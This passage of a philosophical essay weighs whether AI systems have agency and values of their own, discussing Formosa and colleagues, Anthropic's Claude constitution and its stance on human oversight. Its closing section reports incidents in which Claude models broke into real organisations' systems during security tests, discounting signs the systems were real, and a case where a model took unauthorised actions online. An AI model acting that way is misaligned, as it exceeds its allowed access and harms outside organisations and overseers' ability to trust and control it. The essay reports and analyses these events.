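The drone is fictional, so only Voyager is evidence about an existing system. If Voyager is trying to make an iron pickaxe, we can predict that it will look for iron and try somewhere else if it finds none. That is a reasonable case for goal-directed agency, and a fair one for choice. But the preferences that a model reported in a questionnaire failed the same test, because they didn't predict how well it would write for a cause it favoured. We may be justified in saying that a system has the goal of making a pickaxe, but not that it has a settled view about which lives matter most.

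In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. In their view, AI systems operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", and any goals we see in them when we take the intentional stance are more apparent than real. They add that language models can't learn from experience as it happens.

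The bacterium is an awkward example for them, because it didn't choose its objective either. Natural selection gave it the tendency to seek food and avoid poison. They could reply that a language model, like the welding robot, has nothing at stake, but that is a different objection from the one about pre-programming.

It is also unclear what "pre-programmed" means for a trained system. Engineers choose what to train a model for, such as predicting the next word or earning a high rating, but they don't write down everything it comes to favour as a result. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and it is hard to believe anyone programmed this. The point about learning is sound for a model with fixed weights and no memory, but an agent that remembers what went wrong and changes its tactics has learned something,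 even if its weights stay the same.

Formosa and colleagues have a stronger argument about autonomy, which is a more demanding standard than basic agency. They think an autonomous agent must be able to examine and revise its own values, and must have a decent range of options. A man stuck in a pit who can only choose when to drink his last drop of water has a choice, but he isn't directing his life. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes values on the systems and leaves them unable to question those values.

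Upbringing imposes values from outside on everyone, so that comparison depends mostly on its second half, whether a model can question its values. This is partly an empirical matter. A model can write a criticism of a principle that it usually follows, but it is harder to show that the criticism would change its later behaviour, particularly if it retains nothing from the conversation.

### Values that somebody else wrote down

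Martela and his opponents agree that developers pass values on to their systems. Anthropic does so openly. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document to train them. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its contributors.

The constitution mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules. It accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable, but says that rules often fail in unforeseen situations. It also warns that training a narrow habit can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping people. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that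 models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic is therefore giving up some regularity in Claude's behaviour to make its aims more consistent.

The constitution describes Claude having "good personal values" as a person can while also being very good at a job. Anthropic explains its reasons because it wants Claude to understand them and "ideally agree" with them. This suggests a view close to that of many compatibilists, that values from somebody else can still become one's own through understanding and accepting the reasons for them.

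That is the developer's hope, but the comparison with oppression is a serious objection. Formosa and colleagues, who were not writing about the constitution, point out that people sometimes sincerely endorse the values that an oppressive upbringing gave them. A model's agreement is open to the same suspicion, because the training that gives it the values may also teach it to agree with them. If so, we learn little by asking the model whether it agrees.

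As with the manipulation arguments, it doesn't follow that the values can't be the model's own. To find out what the agreement depends on, researchers could give a model a good argument against one of its principles and a bad argument of the same length, and see whether only the good one led it to change its mind and act differently in later tasks. If both arguments worked equally well, or neither ever did, the model's agreement would look more like a habit than a judgement.

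Under the constitution, Claude should also not, for now, undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it disagrees and is confident in its reasoning, because training is imperfect and its values might be wrong without its knowing. This restricts what Claude may do, but it doesn't settle whether its values are its own. A new surgeon may be sure she is right and still stop when a senior colleague tells her to, and her medical judgement is still her own.

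### A misconfiguration and a disposition

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company had disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and it was connected.

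The assessment attributed the incidents only partly to this mistake. It judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The misconfiguration and the recklessness could both be causes, although noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that the assessment contradicts the explanation the company gave in July. Suppose a driving instructor tells a learner that a road is closed for practice, but somebody has left the barrier open. The learner sees other cars coming, doesn't slow down, and crashes. The accident could have been prevented by closing the barrier or by driving more carefully.

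The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, and their disposition explains why they carried on when there were signs that the systems were real. Neither explanation makes the other less important. Blaming the disposition also doesn't excuse Anthropic, which trained the models and deliberately ran them without their usual safeguards for the tests.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so accidental access can't explain what happened. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently investigate the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, and has given it access to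 the transcripts and to employees. An outside check is useful because a company that both trains a model and arranges its tests has an interest in how people divide the blame between the model and the tests.
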